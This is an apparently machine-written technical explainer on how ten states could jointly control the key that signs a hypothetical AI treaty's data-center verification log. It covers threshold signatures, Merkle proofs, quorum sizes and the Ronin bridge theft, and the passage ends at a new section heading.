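# Threshold signatures and multi-party key ceremonies for treaty log signing keys

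## What a treaty log key signs and why no state should hold it alone

Threshold signatures and multi-party key ceremonies let several parties control one cryptographic key together, so that no party can use it alone. They are useful when parties that distrust each other must rely on the same signed record, as they would under a treaty on artificial intelligence. Suppose ten states agree to restrict automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to design and train more capable ones. Data centers keep running for permitted work, and the states want a record of what ran in them. Each state must be able to rely on that record when a rival hosts the data center, and years later when states dispute whether someone has altered it.

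*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a record could be made. Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world would compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of some data. The same data always give the same hash, the smallest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find other data that match it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later the inspecting state picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them, and a secure facility checks those data against the operator's account without showing them to the inspectors. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips would produce at most about 6.3 quadrillion hashes a year, or 200 petabytes, though hashing the traffic in bigger pieces would cut that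 by orders of magnitude.

That design involves two parties, the operator and the inspecting state. An optical splitter gives both the same stream of hashes, so each can keep its own copy and neither has to trust the other about what the devices sent. With ten states, most will have no equipment on the cable and must accept someone else's statement of what the hashes were, such as a signed checkpoint.

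### A log with eight entries

A log is an append-only record in which anyone can detect a later deletion or alteration. It is usually built as a Merkle tree, a structure made of hashes of hashes. Suppose a log has eight entries, each containing one hour's hashes from one data center. The log's operator hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair to get four. Repeating this gives two hashes, then a single hash called the root. If someone changes entry 3, its hash changes, and so do the hash over entries 3–4, the hash over entries 1–4, and the root. A state that has kept the root, which is 32 bytes long with the common hash function SHA-256, can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

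A state also does not need the whole log to check one entry. To confirm that entry 3 is in an eight-entry log, it needs the entry itself, the hash of entry 4, the hash over entries 1–2 and the hash over entries 5–8, from which it can recompute the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash, so even a log with 6.3 quadrillion entries would need at most 53 hashes, which take up less than two kilobytes.

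A checkpoint is a short signed statement of the log's size and root. Suppose a state kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries and now receives one for eight. It asks for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that entries have only been added since the older checkpoint. Here the proof has three hashes, covering entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The state combines the first two hashes, which should give the old root. It then combines the last two and joins the result to the first, which should give the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had removed entry 3 after the older checkpoint, it could not have produced three hashes that pass both tests.

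These techniques are well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) says Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, standardized them. Designers of AI records have since borrowed them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for funding decisions made with AI, and *NovaFabric* (2026) applies one to AI agent runs.

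Anyone can compute a tree over invented entries, so a root alone doesn't show who produced it. A digital signature ties the root to a signer. The signer uses a private key to produce signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. If a single digit of the signed statement changes, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The treaty would publish the public key, and every state would use it to check the signature on every checkpoint. Organizations usually keep an important private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs with it without revealing it. An HSM makes the key hard to steal, but it doesn't restrain whoever has the authority to operate it.

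### What a sole key holder could do

If one of the ten states held the private key alone, it could sign a false history. It could drop entry 3, rebuild the tree and sign the new root, and the signature would be valid. A state with an older checkpoint would notice, because no consistency proof connects that checkpoint to the new root. But *NovaFabric* states that this protection works only if the checker has retained a checkpoint, and a state that joined the treaty last month has none. If the holder left the entry out before it signed anything, there would be no earlier checkpoint to compare against.

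The holder could also show different histories to different states by maintaining two trees, one with entry 3 and one without, and signing checkpoints for both. Each tree grows properly and passes every consistency proof, so neither audience can find anything wrong until they compare checkpoints. They would then have conflicting checkpoints, meaning signed checkpoints of one log that cannot both be true, which are good evidence against the key holder. But somebody has to make the comparison. According to *NovaFabric*, Certificate Transparency identified this "split-view" attack but left the defense to a separate mechanism for exchanging checkpoints. *NovaFabric* instead has independent witnesses add their own signatures to each checkpoint, which is already a modest form of joint control.

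A cruder option is to stop signing. Entries logged after the last checkpoint then have no signature, and the states can no longer settle what those entries contained. Unlike a split view, a refusal is visible at once, and it may have consequences for the state that refuses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or could define refusal itself as a violation. But if one state holds the key alone, its refusal deprives all ten states of the signed record, including the record of data centers on other states' territory.

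Finally, the holder could disown a signature. A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but not who. A government confronted with an awkward checkpoint can announce that intruders copied the key last spring, and no mathematical test will refute it. Every checkpoint signed since then comes into doubt, including the genuine ones. The excuse is credible because a stolen key does allow forgery. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that if an AI chip proves its location with a private key, whoever extracts the key can fake the location. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, notes that a cheater who can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction is harder to deter. A sole key holder could use a claim of theft in the same way.

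Giving the key to an international secretariat would still leave it with a single holder. The host government could pressure the staff, and one successful break-in would be enough to compromise the key.

### Any seven of ten

The alternative is to divide control so that any seven of the ten states can use the key together, but no smaller group can. Cryptographers call this k-of-n control, and the number of parties needed, in this case seven, is the threshold.

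A vault with padlocks can enforce a seven-of-ten rule without a guard to count the states. The door has one padlock for every possible group of six states, and only the four states outside that group get keys to it. Any six states therefore face one padlock that none of them can open. Any seven can open every padlock, because only six states lack the key to each one. The vault needs 210 padlocks, and each state carries 84 keys. Cryptography achieves the same result by hiding the signing key in a polynomial and giving each state a single short secret, called a share. Six shares together are no help in finding the signing key.

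Under this rule, seven states would have to agree to sign a false history, or to sign a second version of the log for a different audience. Because any two groups of seven out of ten overlap, some states would have to sign both versions. Blocking signatures takes four states acting together, so no state can do it alone. If a government reports that its share of the key was stolen, that theft alone cannot account for a signature, which requires seven shares. All of this assumes that the seven states are to some degree independent of one another, which the members of a close alliance may not be.

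### What a joint signature does not show

A checkpoint signed by seven states shows that a quorum, a group large enough to sign, accepted a record, but not that the record is true or complete. If a data center runs a forbidden research project on machines that no device monitors, nothing about the project enters the log. Seven states can then sign in good faith, and every proof will still be valid.

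*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states this as a formal result. If the audited party omits a violation, the entries it submits and the checkpoint over them are the same as if no violation had occurred, so the checker cannot tell the two cases apart. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an AI agent's own software kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The agents were far smaller systems than a data center, but the reason for the difference applies there too. A log's completeness depends on who captures the evidence, and adding signers does not improve it.

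For a data center, completeness depends on the monitoring devices and the physical security around them. Cankaya and colleagues say their design assumes that the monitored cables are the only way out of the building. Even on those cables, an operator could hide information in the text that its AI models produce. They estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

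The signing states see hashes and not the activity behind them, so inspectors need to check separately that the records are true, which they do by challenging randomly chosen entries. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges will expose the misreporting with a probability of 96%. The test depends on the joint signature, which fixes the record before anyone knows which entries the inspectors will pick, so the operator cannot rewrite an entry once the challenge arrives.

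### Proposals for AI agreements in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty restricts automated AI research, and governments have not gone beyond talks. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' differing descriptions of the agreement, a White House text about "super intelligence" and a Chinese one about AI. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a further understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, though neither side had explained how it would work.

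Researchers have gone much further than governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement close to the one imagined above, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The 2024 survey by Scher and Thiergart includes a scheme in which each data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. Inspectors check the registry, then determine whether the remaining unexplained chip time is enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification that could back each other up: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining special hardware in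 data centers with a separate, mutually verified data center that does the checking.

Little of this is ready for use. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper of November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the technical tools would later allow the data centers to restart. If that is right, a log and its signing key belong to the later stage of an agreement, when monitored data centers are running again.

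The published designs offer little guidance on who should hold such a key. The design by Cankaya and colleagues uses two copies of the hashes and has no log signing key. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has the network taps sign their hashes, but it leaves open where the verifying party sits and whether the taps should also sign the roots of Merkle structures so that an operator cannot drop some of the hashes unnoticed. The chapter on network taps by Baker and colleagues doesn't specify a holder either, though elsewhere they suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, which applies the same principle to a different power. This gap may exist partly because key custody is both a technical mechanism and an institution, and so falls between two fields. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an international AI agreement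 into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, then analyzes only the technical feasibility of the mechanisms.

The idea of a log key shared by ten states with a threshold of seven is inferred from other fields, not taken from a published AI treaty proposal. The evidence for how it might work comes from cryptography, earlier arms control, and the people who manage the root key of the system that authenticates internet domain names.

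## Choosing between one guarded key, a shared key and separate signatures

States can enforce a seven-of-ten rule in three ways. With a guarded key, an HSM holds the complete private key and signs only when seven states approve. With a shared key, each state holds a share, the complete key exists nowhere, and seven states together produce a single threshold signature. With separate signatures, each state signs with its own private key, and anyone verifying a checkpoint counts the valid signatures. The choice affects whom the states must trust besides one another and what a signature reveals about who signed.

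| | Guarded key | Shared key | Separate signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the secrets | Whole key in one HSM, an approval card with each state | One share with each state | One whole key with each state |
| Verifier's check | One signature, one public key | One signature, one public key | Seven signatures against a list of ten public keys |
| Who could forge | Seven states, or anyone who defeats the HSM | Seven states | Seven states, or anyone who can alter the verifier's list |
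| Signers visible | Only in the HSM's own records | No | Yes |
| Change of members | New list inside the HSM | New shares for every member | New list for every verifier |
| Mixed algorithms | For approvals only | No | Yes |

### The guarded key

Companies that hold digital assets for clients already use guarded keys. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes the practice, in which a program, usually housed in an HSM, verifies each approver's ordinary signature on a proposed transaction and signs the transaction with a master key once there are enough approvals. In a treaty, the delegates would approve a checkpoint instead of a transaction. The managers of the DNSSEC root key also keep whole keys in HSMs.

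Keeping one guarded key in an HSM is the simplest arrangement for everyone outside the device. When a state joins or leaves, the delegates approve a new list of approvers inside the HSM, and the public key stays the same. A departing state's card stops working at once, so the state takes nothing useful with it.

But only software enforces the seven-of-ten rule, and the key could sign without it. Porechna describes the program and the master key as a single point whose compromise bypasses the quorum. An attacker might also break the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count four devices with the top rating for physical security under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken those four, although an older IBM device was broken, and Petrie and Aarne think it unclear how the four would fare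 against state-backed attackers. The state that hosts the HSM would be such an attacker, with years of physical access, and it could also cut the power. A second HSM in another country would protect against a power cut, but it would hold a second complete copy of the key that could be stolen.

### The shared key

A shared key removes the need for a device that everyone has to trust, because the states compute the signature from their shares without ever assembling the key. The result should pass the same verification algorithm as an ordinary signature, according to *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a page from the US standards agency NIST. *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes* (Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao, 2024) explains that the signature also passes under the same public key whichever members took part. A verifier therefore needs no special software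 and may not know that the signer is a group.

How well this prevents cheating depends on the scheme, and researchers still disagree about what counts as a forgery. Suppose an attacker controls two of the ten states, and one honest state contributes its part of the signature on a checkpoint. Under the weakest definition that Cremers and colleagues review, a complete signature made from those three contributions would not count as a forgery, so a security proof under only this definition would not guarantee the seven-of-ten rule. Under the next stronger definition, a signature counts as a forgery unless five honest states contributed in addition to the two corrupt ones. A treaty should require at least that level of security.

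The tools for threshold signing are also less mature. Porechna observes that off-the-shelf HSMs do not perform the specialized calculation that each member contributes to a threshold signature, so states would have to keep their shares in custom devices or on ordinary computers. NIST was still collecting reference material on threshold schemes in April 2026.

Members add or remove a state by resharing, which gives each member a new share under the same public key. Any seven of the old shares can still produce valid signatures. To prevent this, at least four of the ten original holders must erase their old shares, but erasure is hard to prove.

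### Separate signatures

With separate signatures, each state generates its own key, using its own procedure, on an HSM it can buy anywhere. The states need no joint setup. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, by Boneh and Komlo, calls this the trivial scheme and notes that it is widely used, for example in Bitcoin.

The closest precedent in work on AI agreements is Petrie and Aarne's report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). This proposal would add a small processor to AI chips, inside a protective enclosure, to check that the chip's workload obeys agreed rules. Those rules will need updating, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor accept an update only if k of n parties have signed it, to prevent a single party from imposing excessive restrictions.

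In their pseudocode, the processor hashes the update and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signature from a party that is not on its list. It also skips any from a party it has already counted, because otherwise one state could submit its own signature seven times. It checks each remaining signature with the signer's public key and accepts the update as soon as it has counted k valid signatures.

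Petrie and Aarne designed this check for updates, but a verifier could also run it on a checkpoint. They suggest different thresholds for different decisions, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter. A treaty could require seven signatures for a checkpoint and nine for a change of membership. With separate signatures, adding the second threshold takes one more line in the verifier's program, whereas a shared key has its threshold built into the shares.

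Public logs already work this way, and *NovaFabric* follows their pattern by having witnesses add their own signatures to each checkpoint. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* specifies a format for this in which readers look for a quorum of witness signatures. Under the companion protocol *tlog witness*, the log sends each witness the new checkpoint with a consistency proof. The witness signs only if the proof connects the checkpoint to the last one it recorded, so it has to store only one checkpoint per log. The format also allows a witness's key to stand for an additional claim, for example that the witness has copied the log up to that size, whereas a single joint signature cannot show such differences between signers.

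In return, every verifier needs an authentic list of public keys. Sigsum, a logging system for signed software, puts the list in a policy file. The example in Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* lists a log key and two witness keys, with a rule that both witnesses must sign. A treaty's file would list ten keys and require signatures from any seven. If an attacker replaced a verifier's file with one listing seven keys of their own, that verifier would accept forgeries.

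Membership changes can make old records fail verification. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, the developer mchack-work describes how a genuine proof fails once the verifier has dropped a retired witness from its policy. Similarly, if seven states signed a checkpoint in the treaty's first year and two have since left, only five signatures count under the current member list. Verifiers would have to keep every past list with its dates and check each checkpoint against the list in force when the states signed it.

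Stolen keys are a further problem. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, consider a thief who breaks into one party a week. If each state has its own key, the thief has seven keys after seven weeks and can forge a checkpoint, unless somebody has noticed and changed the list of keys. With a shared key, the states could replace their shares every week without changing the public key, and shares from different weeks would not work together.

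### Does signature size matter?

Seven signatures take up more space than one. With Ed25519, a widely used algorithm, each signature is 64 bytes long, so seven take 448 bytes. Signatures are much longer with the newer ML-DSA, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* gives 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, the middle of its three versions, so seven take 23,163 bytes.

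The size of the signatures hardly matters for a log signed hourly. The ML-DSA-65 signatures for all 8,760 hours in a year would take up 203 megabytes, while the network hashes from one large AI cluster could reach 200 petabytes, about a billion times as much. Even if the states signed every second, the signatures would fill only 730 gigabytes a year. The list of ten public keys adds a one-time 20 kilobytes.

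Signature size matters little here, although compactness is a common reason for choosing threshold signatures. An inspector who challenges 3,200 entries can check all of them against the same checkpoint. Size could matter if the verifier were a very small device, or if the log attached a full set of signatures to every entry.

### Which seven states signed

Suppose seven of the ten states sign a false checkpoint and the other three find out. If the states use separate signatures, the signatures on the checkpoint show which seven signed. A plain threshold signature doesn't show who signed, so any of the 120 possible groups of seven could be responsible, and an innocent state cannot prove that it wasn't involved. Two conflicting checkpoints would prove that at least four states had signed both, but not which ones. With a guarded key, the HSM could record who approved each request, but that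 record is only as trustworthy as the HSM.

In an example from Boneh and Komlo, anonymity helps a company that splits a web server's key among several machines and does not want attackers to learn how many they must break into. A treaty would publish its threshold anyway, so there is little to gain from hiding it.

A list of names in the signed statement does not prove which seven states signed it because, as Boneh and colleagues explain, the signers can lie. States 1 to 7 could sign a checkpoint that lists states 4 to 10 as its signers, and the signature would be valid. The signature itself therefore has to identify the signers. In principle this takes very little space, since 7 bits are enough to identify one group out of 120, and cryptographers have built accountable schemes far more compact than a bundle of separate signatures.

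Even with separate signatures, a state could not easily show that it had never signed a second version of the log. Petrie and Aarne note a similar problem with updates, where a signature easily proves that a party approved an update, but proving that it did not would probably require evidence from every device that holds the party's key.

Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise called private accountability. The public sees a signature that reveals neither the signers nor the threshold, but anyone with a secret tracing key can identify the signers. In outline, the signers produce an accountable signature, which could be a bundle of seven separate signatures, and encrypt it so that the tracing key can decrypt it. They attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a reader check that the encrypted signature is valid without seeing it.

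This might appeal to a government willing to endorse a checkpoint that embarrasses an ally, but not in public. But the treaty would have a second secret to guard, because the holder of the tracing key could expose signers at will. Boneh and Komlo suggest dividing that key among several parties. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the original scheme's centralized model. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* objects that nothing restrains the tracer, and adds witnesses to the tracing.

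Private accountability doesn't save space for a group this small, either. With ten members, a signature from the simpler of Boneh and Komlo's two efficient constructions contains 39 numbers, or about 1.2 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. That is nearly three times the size of seven Ed25519 signatures. If the states don't mind one another knowing who signed, separate signatures are easier.

### A seal in addition to signatures

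Porechna's own proposal keeps separate signatures and adds a secret that only a quorum can use. The members create two random numbers, k₁ and k₂, which exist only as shares. To approve an operation, each member hashes the operation to a number x, calculates its part of k₁x + k₂ from its shares, and signs the result with its ordinary key. The verifier checks the signatures, confirms that the members used the shares they received at setup, and combines seven parts into k₁x + k₂, called the seal.

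A thief with seven signing keys would pass a simple count of signatures but could not produce the seal if the members store their shares elsewhere. As with any scheme based on separate signatures, members can also use different signature algorithms, and a member can switch algorithms just by registering a new public key. The drawback of mixing algorithms is that if three of the ten states used a broken one, a forger would need only four more states' keys.

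Members reveal their shares of k₁ and k₂ when they approve an operation, so each pair of numbers works only once. An hourly log would use 8,760 pairs a year. Preparing that many is practical. Porechna calculates that a group of twenty could prepare 10,000 pairs with each member sending about 12 megabytes.

The bigger difficulty is that verifiers must know which pairs the members have already used, since anyone can calculate new seals from a used one. An inspector who opened the archive ten years later without a trusted record of used pairs could rely only on the signatures. The seal therefore suits a decision that one device makes once better than a checkpoint that many people will check for years. Porechna suggests using it as the lock on a guarded key, where the HSM tracks the pairs and signs only if both the signatures and the seal are correct. The idea is new, and the published program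 is a demonstration with tests for groups of three and five.

### A ceremony key and a working key

Seven delegates cannot meet every hour to sign a checkpoint. A key used every hour has to be available on working machines, where intruders have more chances to reach it. The usual solution is two levels of keys. The states use a ceremony key only a few times a year, to sign a certificate for a working key, which signs the checkpoints.

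The certificate would contain the public working key, the name of the log and the dates between which the key is valid. A verifier would check the certificate with the public ceremony key, then check the checkpoint with the working key in the certificate. If certificates lasted three months, the states would hold four ceremonies a year, and each certificate would cover about 2,190 checkpoints. If someone stole a working key, the states could certify a new one without changing the public ceremony key that every verifier had installed.

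The two levels can take different forms. One certificate could list ten working keys, one for each state, and require any seven to sign. This would solve the problem of distributing lists, because a verifier with the public ceremony key can authenticate every list, past or present. The dates on each certificate would also show which states' signatures counted at any given time.

Boneh and colleagues designed a similar scheme. At the start of each period, the parties refresh their shares of a long-lived key, generate new signing keys that allow attribution, and certify these with the long-lived key. Every signature then comes with the current public key and its certificate.

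In their design all the parties, not just a threshold of them, must take part in certifying, so that the others can't frame an innocent party. If seven of the ten states could certify working keys alone, they could invent a key, certify it as an eighth state's, and use it to frame that state. But requiring unanimity would let any state block the next certificate. A treaty could keep the seven-of-ten rule and have each state also announce its working key through its foreign ministry, so that others could spot an invented key.

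The states could also do without a ceremony key. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an approved update can change the list of authorized signers. A treaty could print ten public keys in an annex and let the signers on each list authorize the next list. That may be enough if only ten governments check the log. A ceremony key is more useful when inspectors, companies and thousands of devices check it too, because each of them can install one public key and ignore the earlier lists.

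### Conditions that favor each form

Separate signatures suit the working keys in the ten-state example best because the group is small, its members want to know who signed, and they may not agree on an algorithm or trust one another's hardware. The case for separate signatures would be weaker if membership changed every few months, or if governments would sign only in confidence.

A shared key is better when verifiers need a single public key that lasts for years and no state will accept a complete key on another's territory. Both conditions probably apply to the ceremony key. The states would have to accept a more complicated setup and less familiar hardware. They could tolerate slow signing because they would use the key only a few times a year.

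A guarded key makes sense if the states can agree on a site and inspect the device together, or if the algorithm they want has no practical threshold version. Like a shared key, it suits the ceremony key better than hourly signing, because delegates can watch the device throughout a short ceremony but not all year. The idea of placing a shared or guarded ceremony key above ten separate working keys is inferred from digital-asset custody and public logs, not taken from a published AI treaty proposal.

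## Setting the number of states that must sign

Whichever form of control the states choose, they must decide how many of them have to sign. A higher threshold makes a false checkpoint harder to produce, but it also allows fewer refusals to stop the log. The seven-of-ten rule is a compromise between these two risks.

### Three conditions

Let n be the number of parties, t the threshold and f the number of dishonest parties. A dishonest party may do anything with its key or share, including signing two conflicting checkpoints or withholding its signature. An honest party signs only checkpoints it has checked, and never two that conflict.

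A forgery, meaning a checkpoint that every honest party would reject, needs t dishonest signers, or seven under the seven-of-ten rule.

If t of n states must sign, the smallest group that can block a signature by refusing has n − t + 1 states. When seven of ten must sign, that is 10 − 7 + 1, or four states.

Conflicting checkpoints are easier to produce than a forgery, because honest states can help without knowing it. Suppose the log's operator shows one history to some states and a different one to others. The two versions need t signatures each, so with only n states, at least 2t − n must sign both. Honest states sign only the version they are shown, so any state that signs both is dishonest. A conflict is therefore impossible if 2t − n is greater than f. If seven of ten states must sign, 2t − n is four. Four dishonest states could sign both versions and collect the other three signatures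 for each from the six honest states. With only three dishonest states, the two versions together would be one signature short.

*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the same inequality as a safety condition for PBFT, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on one record even if some of them are malicious.

The argument depends on honest states remembering what they have signed. If a state restores its signing computer from an old backup, it could sign a second version in good faith. *Enabling Threshold Custody for the Lightning Network with Nested Threshold Multi-Signatures* (Gerhart, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a payment system built on Bitcoin. Signers that keep no record of what they signed could be tricked into approving an outdated balance, and the other side could then claim all the funds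 as a penalty. The signers therefore have to agree on the latest balance before they sign.

For ten states, the conditions give the results below. The last column assumes that each state is available 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Threshold | Dishonest states needed to forge | Refusals that block signing | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Most double-signers that cannot cause a conflict | Chance of reaching a quorum |
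|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | No protection | 99.99% |
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 7 of 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 98.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 93.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 34.9% |

If five of ten states must sign, two separate groups of five can each reach the threshold. An operator who shows each group a different history can then get conflicting checkpoints signed, even if all ten states are honest. A three-of-seven rule, like the one for the DNSSEC root key, or a five-of-twelve rule, as in one proposal for the DNS root, would have the same weakness if the signers worked remotely. The DNSSEC signers avoid it by meeting in one supervised room.

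### Why three dishonest states call for a group of ten

A treaty's drafters cannot know whether a dishonest state will double-sign or refuse to sign, so they may want protection against both. If f states refuse, the others must still be able to sign, so t can be at most n − f. Ruling out a conflict requires 2t ≥ n + f + 1. Substituting the largest allowed threshold, t = n − f, gives 2(n − f) ≥ n + f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1.

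Protecting against three dishonest states therefore requires at least ten states, and with exactly ten, the threshold must be seven. Protecting against four would require thirteen states and a threshold of nine. *Secret Quorums* (2024) gives the rule in its usual form, with 3f + 1 members and quorums of 2f + 1 to protect against f dishonest members.

*Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) shows why a group of 3f or fewer members fails. To keep working when f members refuse, a group of n members has to accept quorums of n − f. Two such quorums may share only n − 2f members, which is no more than f, so every shared member could be dishonest.

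The threshold has to change with the membership. *AWARE* (2020) gives the usual quorum size as (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up, where n is the number of members, f is the number of dishonest members tolerated, and n is greater than 3f. If an eleventh state joined, the group would need eight signatures to stay protected against three dishonest states. If one of the original ten left, the remaining nine would need six signatures and could protect themselves against only two dishonest states.

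Drafters could also count double-signers and refusers separately. With s double-signers and r refusers, the conditions combine into s + 2r < n. *Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (2024) gives the same relation in fractions of the group. For ten states, s + 2r can be at most nine, so tolerating one more refuser means tolerating two fewer double-signers. If eight of the ten must sign, the group can withstand five double-signers and two refusers, compared with one double-signer and four refusers if six must sign.

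The kind of dishonesty to expect from a state depends on what it wants. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) considers members who would attack the consistency of a record but don't want to stop it. A state that benefits from the treaty but is hiding a project of its own would fit that description, and a group of such states should choose a high threshold. A state that wants the treaty to fail might prefer to refuse to sign. Refusal is also easier to excuse, since a government can blame a technical fault, whereas with separate signatures a double signature is lasting evidence against the signer. But a conflict that nobody notices does more harm than a late checkpoint. Nobody has data on how states would behave, so equal protection against double signing and refusal is a reasonable default.

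Special hardware could relax the requirement. If each state's HSM refused to sign two checkpoints for the same position in the log, a single shared member would be enough to prevent a conflict. Six of ten would then be safe, and the log could keep operating if four states refused to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests something similar for approving updates to AI chips, with a device that would hold each approver's key and put a serial number or time stamp in everything it signs. The paper leaves the details to further research. Each state would have to trust that the others had not tampered with their own devices, which is the same weakness as with a guarded key.

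The number of members required to sign can also overstate how many shares an attacker must steal to forge a signature. One version of the scheme by Gerhart and colleagues has ten members, requires seven to sign, and tolerates three corrupt members. Its security proof covers the theft of only three shares, so an attacker with four might be able to forge a signature. A treaty should specify both how many states must sign and how many stolen shares the shared key must withstand.

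### The chance of reaching a quorum

States may also fail to sign for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, a change of government or a late delegate. If each of the ten states is available 90% of the time, the chances that exactly seven, eight, nine or ten are available are 5.7%, 19.4%, 38.7% and 34.9%. The chance of reaching seven signatures is the sum of these, 98.7%. If all ten states had to sign, signing would succeed only 35% of the time.

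An hourly log would miss about 112 checkpoints a year under a seven-of-ten rule, about 615 under an eight-of-ten rule, and about 5,700 under unanimity. If the next checkpoint succeeds, a missed one causes only a delay, because each checkpoint covers the whole log. Missing a quorum is more serious for the quarterly ceremonies. The chance that all four in a year reach a quorum on the first attempt is 95% with seven of ten, but 1.5% with unanimity.

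Frank and colleagues did similar calculations for computers that each fail 1% of the time. Moving from four computers with quorums of three to five computers with quorums of four made conflicting records at least 42 times less likely, but a stoppage 1.67 times as likely. Both groups tolerate one fault by the usual count, which doesn't reflect this difference. A treaty's negotiators could use the same method with their own estimate for each state, and the ten estimates would probably not all be the same.

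### Alliances and shared weaknesses

These calculations assume that the states act independently, but allies do not. Suppose four of the ten states belong to an alliance and always act together, and that the alliance and each of the other six states are available 90% of the time. Those six states cannot form a quorum of seven without the alliance, so the chance of reaching a quorum falls from 98.7% to 89.9%, and the failure rate rises about eightfold.

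The alliance's four members could also cheat by signing two versions of the log, showing each version to a different three of the six remaining states, and obtaining seven signatures on each. The f in the conditions must therefore be at least the size of the largest group that might cheat together. A seven-of-ten rule can withstand a cheating alliance of at most three states, and only if every other state is honest.

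Frank and colleagues point out that the probability of a fault can depend on geopolitics, and that one flaw in a widely used security chip can expose many machines at once. If ten governments bought the same HSM, a single flaw in it could expose all ten signing keys. Even careful designers of public logs run into this problem. Glasklar Teknik acknowledges that the three witnesses in Sigsum's first standard policy are run by separate companies with the same parent.

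In March 2022, thieves exploited this kind of dependence to rob the Ronin bridge, which moves cryptocurrency between Ethereum and Ronin, the blockchain for the game Axie Infinity. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the bridge had nine validators, computers that approve transfers with their own keys, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators, so it controlled four of the five signatures needed without holding a majority of the keys.

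Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that the thieves got into Sky Mavis's systems by compromising one employee. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to a separate organization, Axie DAO. In November 2021, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf because the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the thieves could produce all five signatures with access to Sky Mavis alone.

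The attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* puts the total at roughly $625 million. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed it to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organization based in North Korea.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five of the nine validators because some were falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. The thieves' five keys would not have met the new threshold, but any two validators that go offline can stop withdrawals under it. Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause and planned to add more. More validators would have helped only if Sky Mavis neither ran them nor had permission to sign for them.

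A treaty could go wrong in the same way if a small state let an ally sign for it during a staff shortage, or if several states hired one contractor to run their signing computers. The treaty could forbid such arrangements and have inspectors check who has access to each key. It could also require signatures from states that are unlikely to collude.

### Rules based on blocs

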